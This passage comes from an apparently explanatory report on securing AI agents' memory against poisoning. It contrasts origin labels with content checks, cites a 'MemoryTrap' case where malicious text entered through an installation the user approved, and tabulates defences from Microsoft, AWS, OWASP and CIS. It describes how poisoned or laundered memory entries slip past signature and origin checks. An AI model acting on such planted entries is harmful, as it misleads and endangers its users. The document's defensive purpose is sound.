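Labels based on origin do not help if the trusted source is mistaken. A fraudster might phone a finance clerk and persuade them to enter 9020 in the register. A nurse might type a dose ten times too high. TMA-NM would treat both entries as authorised because the people who made them were entitled to. Similarly, in MemoryTrap, the user approved the installation that let the malicious text in. A monitor that trusted all files on the user's computer would have trusted that text too.

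Content checks can catch some of these errors. A comparison with past payments would show that Alder has been using 4417, and a simple range check would flag the dose. Content checks also apply to answers that lead to no action, which TMA-NM does not cover. But they are poor at recognising laundered text, so a high-security agent needs both content and origin checks. The origin check can determine whether an entry may justify an action, while the content check prompts a person to review a surprising value, even one from a trusted source.

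### What companies do, and what they advise

Published guidance often mixes features that exist with features that its authors recommend. The table separates the two.

| Organisation | Documented feature | Recommendation or design principle |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for Microsoft 365 Copilot | Classifiers remove malicious text before storage. Another check compares explicit memory writes with what the user wanted. Audit logs record changes, and administrators can search for and remove data. | Record intent and origin before saving. Enforce access limits outside the model. Check relevance, freshness and tampering again at retrieval. |
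| AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* | AgentCore Memory can separate entries by user and session. It marks outdated records as invalid and keeps them for investigators. | Give each agent access only to the memory it needs. Sign sensitive entries and check the signatures on reading. Set alarms for unusual access, and run test attacks. |

Microsoft's June 2026 account gives no detection or false-removal rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the classifiers work. AWS writes that signature checks catch poisoning attempts, but like SMSR's signatures, they cannot catch a falsehood that the agent itself saves.

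OWASP lists memory poisoning as risk ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its guidelines, quoted in Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, recommend scanning new entries before storage, separating users' memories, and letting unverified entries expire. They also advise against automatically saving an agent's own output as trusted memory, which would limit laundering through summaries. For high-impact entries, OWASP recommends requiring two factors before the agent may use them, such as a score for the entry's origin and a mark showing that a person has verified it. *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), likewise calls for mandatory human involvement in high-impact actions.

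Such advice takes work to follow, and Velida's own health-tracking agent follows only part of it. The agent keeps each conversation separate and does not permanently store raw tool results, but it saves messages without scanning them, never expires conversations, and trusts old and new messages equally. Velida considers some of these gaps acceptable in an agent with one user, but not in one that many people share.
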